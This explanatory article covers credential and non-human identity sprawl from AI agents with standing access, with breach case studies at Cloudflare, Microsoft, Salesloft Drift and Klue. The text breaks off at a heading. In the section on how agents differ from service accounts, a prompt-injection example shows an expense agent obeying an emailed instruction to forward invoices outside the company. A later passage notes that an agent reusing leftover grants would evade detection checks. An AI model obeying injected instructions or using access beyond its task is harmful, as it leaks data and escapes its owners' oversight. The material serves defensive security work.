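# Credential and non-human identity sprawl from AI agents with standing access

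## What are non-human identities, credentials and standing access?

Non-human identity sprawl is the growth of software's accounts, keys and access rights beyond what their owner can list, explain or remove. A non-human identity is an account or registered name that identifies a piece of software, rather than a person, to a computer system. Companies have long used them for backup programs, payroll services and web applications. More recently, they have added them for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on other systems through tools. An agent that files expense claims needs access to the mailbox where receipts arrive and the accounting system where claims go. Someone gives it accounts, keys or tokens for both, and much of that access keeps working after the agent has filed the claims.

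The vocabulary for all this is older than language models, and a single request shows most of it at work.

### One request to a database

Suppose a company runs a small program every night that reads the day's orders from a database and adds them up. The database runs on PostgreSQL, a common open-source system. When the program connects, it gives the name of the database user it wants to connect as, such as "nightly_report". PostgreSQL's *Client Authentication* compares this to logging in to a Unix computer as a particular user. The name doesn't have to belong to a person, and a database that accepts remote connections may have many users with no account on the machine it runs on. The name is an identity, and because the company created it for one program, it is also a service account.

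Anyone could send that name, so the server asks for a credential, which is whatever an identity presents to prove itself or its rights, such as a password, an API key, a token or a certificate. In this step, called authentication, the program sends its password, the server compares it with its own record, and the connection opens. The most common definition in NIST's *authenticate*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", so the term covers software as well as people. "Credential" has a less settled meaning. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity, which has human users in mind, uses the word only for the record that ties an identity to its proof, whereas engineers who manage software usually mean the secret itself.

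The program now tries to read the table of orders. The server has already identified the program, but it must still check whether that identity may read the table. This check is called authorisation, and PostgreSQL bases it on the user name under which the program connected. An administrator had earlier run a command that let "nightly_report" read orders. A permission is the right to do one kind of thing to one kind of resource, so reading orders and deleting orders are two permissions. A grant is an administrator's recorded decision to give one or more permissions. If the program tries to delete an order, the server will refuse even though it has identified the program.

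*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) pictures protection as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with one door and a guard. The guard must know which users may enter, and each user needs a reliable way to identify himself to the guard. The paper calls the entity that receives authorisations a "principal" and describes it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. So if two programs share one identity, no one can tell from the guard's log which of them entered.

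An identity, its credential and its grant each have their own lifetime. An administrator can set an end date on a PostgreSQL password. Without one, the password never expires, according to Crunchy Data's *CREATE ROLE*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual. Even with one, PostgreSQL applies the date only to the password and ignores it when the program logs in by another method. After the password expires, "nightly_report" still exists and still has permission to read orders, so it needs only a new password to work again.

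Grants can also outlast the account they were made to. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that when an administrator deletes a service account, its grants remain for a time, with the account marked as deleted. A new account with the same name does not inherit them, because the platform attaches grants to a hidden unique number and not to the name. Revocation means making a credential or a grant stop working before it would expire. Revoking one credential leaves the grant in place for the next credential to use, so anyone who wants to end a program's access has to decide what to remove.

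### The common forms of access

An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer or developer, who puts it into programs that call the service's application programming interface (API), the part of the service built for other software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents receive and use authority, classes static API keys as bearer secrets. Anyone who has the key can use it, and the service cannot distinguish the intended program from a hijacked one. A key with no expiry date works until somebody revokes it, which the review describes as a manual and irregular step.

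A service account on a large cloud platform is a more elaborate version of "nightly_report". An administrator creates it, it has no password, and on Google Cloud no one can sign in with it through a browser. Usually the account is attached to a machine, and programs on that machine can then reach everything the account has permission to reach. The account lasts until someone disables or deletes it. The platform can supply it with short-lived credentials automatically, or it can use a long-lived key file that works anywhere. Google advises customers to avoid the key file whenever they have a safer choice.

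OAuth is the standard by which a person lets one piece of software act for them in another. Before OAuth, people handed over their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The outside application had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed, and the owner could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. In Hardt's example, a printing service needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner signs in to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for particular permissions over a particular period. The printing service never sees the password. This is delegated access, in which software acts for a named person or organisation within limits that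 they approved.

Access tokens are often short-lived. The sample token in the companion standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), lasts one hour. It comes with a refresh token, which the authorisation server may issue alongside the access token. The printing service sends the refresh token only to the authorisation server, never to the photo site, and gets back a new access token with the same permissions or fewer. Hardt sets no fixed lifetime for refresh tokens, so a person who clicked "approve" for one set of prints may have given the printing service access for as long as the refresh token remains valid.

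Access tokens and refresh tokens also differ in who can use them. Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any party in possession can use exactly as any other possessor can, with no further proof. A refresh token belongs to the application that received it. If that application can keep a secret of its own, the authorisation server also requires that secret, so a thief needs both the token and the secret.

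Web services report the two kinds of refusal under different numbers. By Jones and Hardt's rules a server should answer 401 if the token has expired or the issuer has revoked it, and 403 if the token is sound but the request needs higher privileges than it carries. A program that receives a 401 can ask for a fresh token and try again. After a 403 a fresh token of the same kind is no help, since what the program lacks is permission. (The official label for 401 is, unhelpfully, "Unauthorized".)

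The newest form is workload identity, where a "workload" is a running process or container. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe how it works in SPIFFE, an open framework. An issuing authority checks properties of the requesting process, then gives it a short-lived certificate or token that expires automatically, so no one has to paste a secret into a file. One agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, each of which usually ends with its task, and workload identity can tell them apart without anyone enrolling each one. However, it authenticates "the container and not the content", so it proves which process is calling but gives no assurance about what that process will do next. Surapani and colleagues point out that it also gives the database no information about which person or task the process is working for.

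### Standing access and least privilege

Standing access can be used at any time, whether or not a task needs it. The nightly report takes perhaps one minute to run, but its account can read orders all day.

The opposite of standing access is just-in-time access, which a system issues for one action and then withdraws. In the version that Surapani and colleagues describe, the agent asks to make a particular call. The system issues authority for that call only after checking that the chain of delegation behind the request is valid, that the operation falls within what the person approved, that its details and timing satisfy policy, and that there is enough of a record to trace it afterwards. The agent still needs a credential to make the request, so it usually has a standing identity that proves which program is asking and gives no other access. A thief who stole that standing credential would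 still have to get a request past the check.

Short-lived credentials do not by themselves end standing access. A service account that collects a new one-hour token every hour, under a grant with no end date, has standing access for as long as the grant lasts. The short lifetime limits what somebody can do with a stolen token, but it does not change the grant.

If the company replaces the nightly report with a dashboard and nobody removes the account, the account has leftover access, meaning standing access whose original purpose has ended. Google Cloud warns customers that they may lose track of what each service account is for as the number of accounts grows.

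All of this violates the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. They added that it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when a question of misuse arises. Under a companion principle, access is denied unless someone can justify allowing it.

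NIST's newer wording of *least privilege* gives each entity the minimum resources and authorisations it needs "to perform its function", whereas the 1975 wording refers to a "job". For the nightly report the two words mean the same thing, but for an AI agent they may not. A general office assistant's function never ends, and someone could defend almost any permission as part of it, while each of its jobs ends within the hour. Read strictly, the 1975 wording allows no privileges for a job that is finished.

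Withdrawing access can also cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who revokes a user's access to a file while the user is working on it. Immediate withdrawal may severely disrupt the user, but waiting may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive.

### How an AI agent differs from a service account

An AI agent may well run under a service account, so it can look identical to an ordinary program in a database's records. An ordinary program is stable and uses resources that someone chose in advance. The administrator who sets up a nightly report can read its code, see that it touches one table, and grant access to that table only. An agent receives a goal in ordinary language, picks its tools while it is running, and uses the result of one step to shape the next, so reading its code can't settle which permissions it needs. In *Accelerating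 the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". One way around the problem is to grant broad permissions at the start, which creates standing access.

An agent also bases its choices partly on text that its deployer never saw. An expense agent reads whatever arrives in the mailbox, including messages from strangers, and an attacker can put instructions in a message, which security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose a message tells the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and the agent complies. The mail system correctly authenticates the agent and confirms that it has permission to send mail. A typical OAuth permission such as "send email" doesn't restrict the recipient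 or the reason, so the invoices leave the company.

Attackers have long fed ordinary programs crafted input to make them misuse their accounts. In an ordinary program this is a defect that someone can find and repair, but an agent is useful because it acts on what it reads. Surapani and colleagues treat language models as unreliable, without assuming they are malicious, and argue that a model's decision to call a tool should count as a request for the surrounding system to check.

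An agent's access can also grow without any change to its code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains tools for email or payments, so the original approval understates what it can do. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

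The account left over from the retired nightly report will sit idle until a person finds it and thinks of a use for it. Organisations are now giving AI agents access task by task, such as a mailbox for one job and a customer database for the next. If nobody revokes that access, the agent keeps it and can find new uses for it without a person's help.

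## Why does software's access outlive its purpose?

The retired nightly report kept its account, though nobody at the company decided that it should. Access like this persists because someone who needs a program to run will press for its permissions until it runs, but hardly anyone needs a permission removed. Companies had this problem with service accounts, API keys and OAuth tokens long before they deployed AI agents.

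### Why the access stays

If an administrator forgets to let "nightly_report" read the orders table, the database rejects the request, the report fails that night, and somebody complains by morning. If the administrator instead lets it read every table, the report runs and nobody notices. Both mistakes are easy to make, but only the first produces an error message, so the excess access remains.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found keys of this kind in its 2025 investigations. Integrations let one company's software read or change data in another's, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes some that needed very little access but had keys with broad privileges. In one example, an integration meant only to read logs could also edit or delete storage. Mandiant treats such keys as misconfigurations and doesn't explain how they arose, but an administrator who keeps adding rights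 until the errors stop would create similar ones. After the company retires the report, the account makes no more requests but keeps its rights, because unused permissions cause no errors that would prompt someone to remove them.

Withdrawing access can break things immediately, and an administrator often can't tell in advance which things. In late August 2025 Salesforce, whose software holds companies' customer records, disconnected a supplier called Salesloft after thieves stole tokens from Salesloft's chat product, Drift. As a precaution, Salesforce also cut off Salesloft's main sales platform. According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, salespeople's activity stopped reaching Salesforce, changes to customer records stopped syncing in either direction, and automation rules that relied on those changes did not run. Forecasting pages showed old figures or a set-up screen. To reconnect,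 Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile two sets of data that no longer matched.

Both companies knew about that connection and had documentation for it. An administrator looking at an old key with an unhelpful name has no such documentation. Removing the key brings no visible benefit if it is unused, but if payroll depends on it, payroll will fail and everyone will know who removed it. The administrator therefore has good reason to leave the key alone, even though this is worse for the company.

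The person who knew what a credential was for may have left. Companies usually close employees' own accounts when they leave, but a service account that an employee created stays active under its own name. Klue, a Vancouver firm whose software tracks its customers' competitors, was breached in June 2026 through an old credential, which BetaKit reports came from a limited pilot in 2022. Whittaker (2026) notes in *Klue hack results in data breach at several cybersecurity firms* that, a year before the breach, Klue had said it was preparing to lay off around 100 people, about half its staff. Whittaker could not tell whether the cuts led to lapses in security. Klue might have lost the people who knew about the credential in those layoffs, but this is unproven.

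Keys also multiply as people copy them. A developer might paste one into a configuration file, then a script, then a support ticket so that a supplier can reproduce a fault. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders found long-lived tokens in code repositories, where developers store and share source code, or on a developer's own machine. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves who took the Drift tokens copied companies' Salesforce records, including support cases, and searched the copies for passwords and cloud access keys. The thieves evidently expected that people had typed keys into these records, and Larsen and colleagues advised the victims to search their own records for keys.

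Copies of a key make it harder to remove because revoking the key at the service that issued it disables every copy at once, including those in programs that still work. The owner therefore has to find all of those programs first and give each a new key, but will miss any program whose copy has been forgotten.

Finally, software usually has no set end date to prompt someone to revoke its access. A resignation or the end of a contract sets off a routine, but people often stop using software gradually. In 2022 attackers obtained OAuth tokens that GitHub, the largest host of source code, had issued to two developer services, Heroku and Travis CI. *A Day in the Life of a Security Defender*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many of the affected organisations no longer actively used either service. Their authorisations were still in place, and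 the attackers used them to reach private code. Abandoned experiments are worse still, because a prototype that never went into service is never formally retired.

### Cloudflare, 2023

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects other companies' web traffic, discovered an intrusion on 18 October 2023 and traced it to Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare's quick response had contained the intrusion. But the intruders had obtained a large set of credentials. Cloudflare intended to rotate them all, which means replacing each one so that the old version stops working.

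Cloudflare's staff missed one token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because they mistakenly believed nobody used them, according to the company's own report, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. That is a strange reason to spare a credential, since a company can revoke an unused one without breaking anything. The token let an outside service called Moveworks connect to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which holds its internal wiki and bug tracker. One service account belonged to another outside product, Smartsheet, and had administrative rights over the bug tracker. Another gave access to the source code, and the third gave access to a separate cloud environment that contained no customer data.

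The credentials were still in use, so by a strict definition this was not leftover access. Cloudflare's case is evidence of a slightly different problem. Its capable security team worked through a list of credentials it knew had leaked, but could not correctly identify which were live.

The intruders first tried the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the Okta intrusion. They could not get into Cloudflare's Okta login or customer dashboard, but on 15 November they entered the wiki and the bug tracker. The next day they used the Smartsheet account to create what looked like an ordinary employee's account, and added it to several groups so that they would keep their access if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November they installed remote-control software on the Atlassian server. They opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million tickets,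 including tickets on how Cloudflare rotates secrets and on its response to the Okta breach. They also copied 76 code repositories onto the server, and Cloudflare assumed they had taken the code.

On 23 November the intruders added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group, and two minutes later an automatic alert reached the security team. The team deactivated the account 35 minutes after the alert and the invented employee's account 48 minutes after that. The intruders' last recorded activity was at 10:44 the next morning, about 18 hours after they lost the stolen account. Cloudflare removed the remote-control software a little over an hour later. By then, revoking the original credential was no longer enough, because the intruders had used it to create other ways in.

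The company rotated more than 5,000 production credentials and examined 4,893 systems, which occupied much of its technical staff until 5 January. The intruders had not reached customer data or the global network. Prince and colleagues credit the access limits on each system, which held, for instance, when the intruders tried to reach equipment in a new data centre in São Paulo.

### Microsoft, 2023 to 2024

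The intrusion at Microsoft began with access that fits the strict definition. The attackers, a group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, are part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the US and UK governments. TechTarget's *Microsoft*, a news report on the disclosure, dates their first access to November 2023. They tried a few common passwords against many accounts, a technique called password spraying, and kept the number of attempts low to avoid being blocked. One guess opened an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud set up for testing. The account required only a password.

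Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) describes how attackers used a test account to find and take over an old test OAuth application. The application, a program registered to receive tokens, still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The attackers registered more applications and created a new user to approve them. They then used the old application to grant the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes, and read the email of Microsoft employees, including senior leaders.

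Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, so the attackers had between six and ten weeks before they were detected. It has described both the account and the application only as "legacy", without dating either, so outsiders can't tell how long the application kept its access after the tests ended. Microsoft says it disrupted the activity and denied the attackers further access, but it doesn't list what it shut off. It warns that attackers who take over OAuth applications can keep their access after losing the account they started from, so closing the test account alone would not have been enough.

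Microsoft also remarks that company policy would require multifactor authentication if a team set up the same tenant today, but the policy had not yet covered the old one. Leftover access tends to be less well protected than the access around it because accounts that nobody works on don't get the improvements people make to accounts they use.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) describes Drift, a chat product that companies put on their websites, as an AI chat bot. Drift needed access to each customer's other software to pass what visitors typed to the sales team, so it stored OAuth tokens for many companies. The attackers went after the place where Drift stored these tokens, so they didn't have to trick the chat bot.

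Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Between March and June the attackers were inside Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August they used them to export data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had still not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

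On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that connected Drift to Salesforce. That ended the thefts from Salesforce, but Drift was also connected to other services. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google revoked those tokens. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

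Whether Salesloft could cut off access itself depended on the type of credential. It managed the OAuth connections centrally, so it could invalidate all the affected tokens by rotating its own keys. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys that they managed themselves. Salesloft could not revoke those keys and could only ask each customer to do so in the other service. A customer who missed the notice would still have had a working key that Salesloft's investigators regarded as potentially compromised.

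The attackers probably relied mostly on standing access that was in daily use. Salesloft has not said how many of the stolen tokens belonged to customers who had stopped using Drift, so it is unclear how much leftover access contributed to the breach. The breach shows that when a company approves an integration, the supplier shares responsibility for how long that access lasts, and that the supplier's store of tokens is worth more to a thief than any single token.

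### Klue, 2026

The breach at Klue followed the same route within about a day. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), which gives the findings of the security firm Klue hired, an attacker used a GitHub personal access token on 11 June 2026. Such a token lets a developer's tools into GitHub without a password. This one had been compromised earlier, and CrowdStrike could not establish how. The attacker used it to add code to the service that links Klue to its customers' other software, and the code collected the customers' tokens. SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust, LastPass Impacted by Klue-Salesforce Incident* counted more than a dozen organisations that confirmed thefts from their Salesforce systems, including the password-manager company LastPass, which lost customer data. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from the US brokerage industry's regulator, adds that the attackers,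 who called themselves Icarus, then extorted the victims.

Accounts differ on the credential the attackers used first. Huntress, a security company that was itself a victim, published its investigation on 18 June. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) summarises Huntress's finding that the attackers entered with a long-dormant API credential that Klue had made for an integration prototype and then abandoned. FINRA calls it a service-account credential. Klue's summary of CrowdStrike's findings mentions neither the prototype nor the credential's age. These accounts may describe one credential or more than one. If Huntress and BetaKit are right, the credential still worked about four years after the experiment ended.

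Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June. That morning Klue shut down the affected parts of its integration service, disabled the compromised GitHub tokens and rotated its OAuth credentials. CrowdStrike found no sign of the attacker after that date. Klue responded quickly compared with the other breaches, but too late for its customers, because the attacker had used their tokens to access their data within hours of the theft. Klue has since blocked personal access tokens across its GitHub organisation.

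Klue's "previously compromised" token fits a wider pattern. Mandiant found that attackers in 2025 were using non-human identities they had stolen in earlier intrusions. If owners never revoke old credentials, attackers can use them indefinitely.

### How common these breaches are

The available figures cover more than leftover access. The security company Sophos surveyed 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders for a May 2026 report, summarised in Security Management (2026). In the previous twelve months, 71 percent of their organisations had suffered at least one identity-related breach, and breached organisations reported three incidents on average. Weak management of non-human identities was the second most common cause, at 40.6 percent, just behind human error at 42.7 percent.

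Sophos's category of weak management includes static credentials, API keys in source code and orphaned service accounts. Only the last is clearly leftover access. The percentages add up to far more than 100, so respondents could name several causes, and 40.6 percent is not the share of breaches that began with a service account or a key. Organisations with weak management reported recovery costs nearly $150,000 above the $1.64 million average, but a company that neglects its service accounts may well neglect other things that make recovery expensive.

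Investigators who count how intruders first got in report lower numbers. In Mandiant's cases from 2025, software flaws accounted for 32 percent of the known entry routes, stolen credentials for 9 percent (down from 16 percent the year before) and compromise of a third party for 5 percent. In the cloud, according to SecurityWeek's (2026) report on the same research, third parties accounted for 17 percent, stolen credentials for 16 percent and software flaws for 6 percent. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83 percent of compromises in the second half of 2025 to identity compromise, but that figure includes cases in which attackers deceived people over the phone.

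None of these studies separated credentials whose purpose had ended from credentials in everyday use. Published breach reports can't fill this gap, because companies write them only after discovering an intrusion. Leftover accounts that were never attacked, or whose attacks went unnoticed, don't lead to a report.

### What people had to do that an agent might not

People carried out all four breaches. Drawing on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, Mandiant concluded that 2025 was not a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, although attackers increasingly used AI in the early stages of their work. The vast majority of successful intrusions that year still came from human and systemic failures.

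The human attackers had to get access and then find out what it opened. Cloudflare's intruders began by trying credentials on systems that refused them, and searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". An AI agent with access left over from an earlier job can skip the first step, and much of the second if its list of tools still includes the old connection. Breaches by Russian intelligence officers or extortionists offer little evidence about whether an agent would use that connection.

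These cases are more informative about detection. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, so a valid token used from any other address was suspect. Microsoft traced its intruders through unusual requests to its mail system, and Cloudflare's alert went off when a service account was added to an administrators' group. Each of these signals depends on the attacker doing something the legitimate software would not do. An agent that reuses an old grant would connect from its normal address, under its own name, with a credential its owner issued to it, so it would pass checks on where a token comes from. It would not trigger an alert on permission changes either, because it already had the permission it needed. To notice anything wrong, the owner would have to know which task the agent was working on and that the task gave it no reason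 to use that system. The companies in these cases often did not know what their credentials were for.

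## How does an AI agent get access, and what remains when its task ends?

An AI agent can get access in five main ways. It can run inside a person's account, use a key stored in its settings, or act under an OAuth grant that a person approved. An administrator can also give it its own identity in the organisation's directory, or another agent can pass on some of its access.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, criticises five habits in how companies and individuals handle agents' access: sharing credentials with agents, relying on static keys, granting broad access, running agents in people's local accounts, and asking people to approve too much. The post draws on comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues and on talks with industry. It shows what practitioners worry about, but it gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common each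 habit is.

The expense agent could get its access to the mailbox and the accounting system by any of the five routes.

### Inside a person's own account

The quickest way to give an AI agent access is to run it on an employee's laptop while the employee is logged in. The agent can then open the employee's files, run commands under the employee's name and use any logins saved on the computer. An employee can also give the agent a password, which NIST says has quickly become common.

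The accounting system's log attributes the agent's actions to the employee. If the agent claims £4,000 instead of £400, the company will struggle to prove that the employee didn't do it. The same problem arises with agents that use a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, such agents bypass the controls that services build into their APIs, and a service can hardly tell their actions from the user's.

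After the task ends, an agent that is still installed can do anything the employee can do. Nobody can revoke the agent's access separately, because the accounting system has no record of an agent. The employee can uninstall the program, but if it kept a copy of the password, the employee has to change the password everywhere. OAuth's designers wanted to end this situation.

This route does have one natural end. When the employee leaves, the company closes the employee's account, and the agent loses its access too.

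### A key in a settings file

Many agents reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. The agent's application connects to an MCP server, a program that offers the model a list of tools, such as "search the mailbox" or "create a claim". When the model picks a tool, the server sends the request to the mail or accounting system. According to South, MCP's initial design did not include authentication, and its developers added it after feedback.

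The MCP server needs its own credential for the mail system. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, a server that runs on the same machine as the agent should take its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. People often write those settings, including keys, into a plain text file. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed credentials, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files. Nearly 20 percent were Google API keys and 14 percent were PostgreSQL connection strings, which typically contain a database username and password. According to the article, this happens partly because developers copy and deploy sample configurations with keys written into them.

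MCP servers can also run remotely, and then the agent has to authenticate to the server as well. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 2,312 (29 percent) relied on a static token or API key and 2,428 (30 percent) used OAuth, while many others exposed their tools without any authentication. These figures cover only the connection from agent to server. The server uses a different credential to connect to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub, and South notes that MCP has not fully standardised how the server obtains it.

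The mail system can identify a valid key and the account it belongs to, but not who is using it. NIST points out that an API key usually gives access to the whole API. Only someone with administrative rights at the mail service can revoke the key. Deleting the MCP server from the agent's settings removes only one copy of the key. Anyone with another copy can still use it, though the employee who deleted the server may think the access has ended.

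### An OAuth grant and its refresh token

In the OAuth route, the employee approves a list of permissions at the mail service, and the agent's application receives an access token and often a refresh token. Agents have a particular need for refresh tokens because they may keep working long after the user's last interaction and may need further privileges as they learn more (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). The July 2026 revision of MCP therefore documents how an application can ask for refresh tokens, though the authorisation server still decides whether to issue one.

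The same revision clarifies what happens when an agent needs more than the person first approved. Suppose the expense agent has permission to read mail, tries to send a message and gets a 403 refusal that names the missing permission. Under MCP's rules, the application should then request a new token covering the missing permission and all those it requested before, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. But an agent that works through ten varied tasks under one connection may end up with the permissions for all ten. The rules don't describe a step for giving up a permission once the operation is over.

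The mail service receives the employee's name and the application's registered name, though the registered name may not be informative. South warns that MCP's original registration method let any application register itself automatically, with no link to an accountable developer, which produced large numbers of anonymous clients. MCP has since deprecated that method in favour of one in which the application publishes a description of itself at a web address.

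The employee, the mail service or the organisation's administrator can revoke the grant without changing the password. Some services also withdraw it automatically. According to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a software vendor's guide, a Google refresh token stops working after six months without use, or if the user changes the password and the token covers Gmail. Unless someone revokes the grant or such a rule applies, the agent can still read the mailbox the next day.

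### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways software can act for a person. With impersonation, the software has the person's rights within a defined context, where the receiving service cannot distinguish it from the person. With delegation, the software keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as the person's representative.

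An impersonation token names the employee in a field called "sub" (subject). A delegation token also names the agent, in a second field called "act" (actor). With a delegation token, the accounting system can record that the expense agent filed the claim on the employee's behalf. It could also block agents from some actions that it allows people to take, such as changing the bank account for reimbursements.

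To get a delegation token, the agent sends the authorisation server the employee's existing token and its own credential. The server checks both and issues a new token that names both the employee and the agent. If the agent sends only the employee's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Otsuka and colleagues warn that when companies apply ordinary OAuth to agents without this exchange, the agents tend to replay the user's token or use broad static keys. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a working version for companies, in which the central login system adds the agent's name during the exchange. According to the paper, the most common setup error is to check the employee's token as if it were meant for the gateway rather than the agent.

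Delegation makes it easier to tell who did something and to cut off one agent without locking out a person, but it does not limit how long the agent's access lasts. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can be narrow, brief or limited to a single use, while a delegation token can be based on a grant with no end date. They recommend limiting the permissions and lifetime of both kinds of token.

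### An identity in the directory

Several vendors now let administrators add AI agents to a company's directory, its central list of accounts. In Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, every agent identity is created from a template called a blueprint. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent" that a company deploys separately for North America, South America, large customers and start-ups. Each deployment has its own identity, but all share one blueprint.

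The blueprint holds the credentials and collects tokens on the agent's behalf, as long as a user or an administrator has consented to the permissions. The agent identity has no password or key, so nobody has to put one in the agent's settings, where it could leak. But anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could presumably collect tokens for every agent built from it. If the agent works alone, the token names the agent as its subject. If it works for a signed-in employee, the token names the employee as subject and the agent as actor, which is delegation in the sense above.

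A new agent inherits permissions from its blueprint. It can gain more through access packages, which Microsoft allows the agent, its owner or its sponsor to request. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes owners as the technical administrators who run the agent, and sponsors as the business owners who are responsible for its purpose, its lifecycle and reviews of its access. A sponsor is meant to know what the agent is for, knowledge that was missing in several of the breaches in the previous section.

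Revocation is easier here than on any other route. An administrator can disable one agent, disable every Sales Assistant at once, or withdraw one permission from all of them. But somebody still has to do it, because an agent identity doesn't disappear when the agent finishes a task. Some older systems accept only user accounts, so Microsoft lets an administrator give an agent a user account as well. Microsoft says this account stays in the directory after an administrator deletes the agent identity. It can't sign in, but it doesn't appear as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it by hand.

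By default, Microsoft's audit logs show an agent's actions as those of an ordinary application, and its user account's actions as those of an ordinary user. An investigator therefore has to look up each identifier to learn that an agent was involved.

### Passing access to a sub-agent

An agent may hand parts of its task to other agents. The expense agent might start one sub-agent to read receipts and another to check exchange rates. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can bring their own memories and credentials, and that authority can gradually change as it passes from one agent to the next.

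In the simplest arrangement, the expense agent shares its token with its sub-agent, the receipt reader. The sub-agent then has all of its parent's permissions, and its requests to the mail system appear to come from the expense agent. In a more careful arrangement, either agent exchanges the token for a new one. Under the scheme by Jones and colleagues, each exchange can add a layer to the token's "act" field, so the token names the employee, the receipt reader as the current actor and the expense agent as an earlier one. The receiving service must base its decision only on the employee and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information.

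Such a chain shows who passed access to whom but does not narrow that access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that permissions ought to narrow at each step, yet nothing in the grant makes them do so. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent at the end of the chain may request and receive wider permissions than an intermediary held, because only the agent's own request limits what the exchange grants. Whether that happens depends on the authorisation server's policy.

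Revocation has a similar gap. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one. A system may pass a revocation down the chain, but the standard does not generally require it. If the employee cancels the expense agent's access, a sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires. The damage is usually limited, since authorisation servers don't normally issue a refresh token in an exchange, and the tokens in the standard's examples last one minute and one hour.

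Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder make a copy with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer. But South points out that the issuer has no clear and immediate way to cancel copies that agents have already passed on. South suggests capping how many operations a token allows, to limit the harm if revocation comes late.

The table compares the five routes for an agent that finished its work yesterday and whose access nobody has touched since.

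| Route | What the receiving service sees | Who can revoke the access | What still works the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own account | The person | The person or employer, often only by shutting the person out too | Everything the person can reach, if the agent is still installed or kept the password |
| Key in a settings file | The account that the key belongs to | An administrator of the service that issued the key | The key, in every copy, with all its permissions |
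| OAuth grant | The person and the application's registered name | The person, the service or the organisation's administrator | Everything the person approved, if the agent has a refresh token |
| Directory identity | The agent, or the person with the agent as actor | A directory administrator, for one agent or for all of its kind | The identity and all its permissions |
| Access from another agent | The parent agent, or the person with the sub-agent as actor | The issuer of the token, though revoking the parent's access may not reach it | A shared token for as long as the parent's, or an exchanged token until it expires |

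### The lifetimes of the token, the grant and the identity

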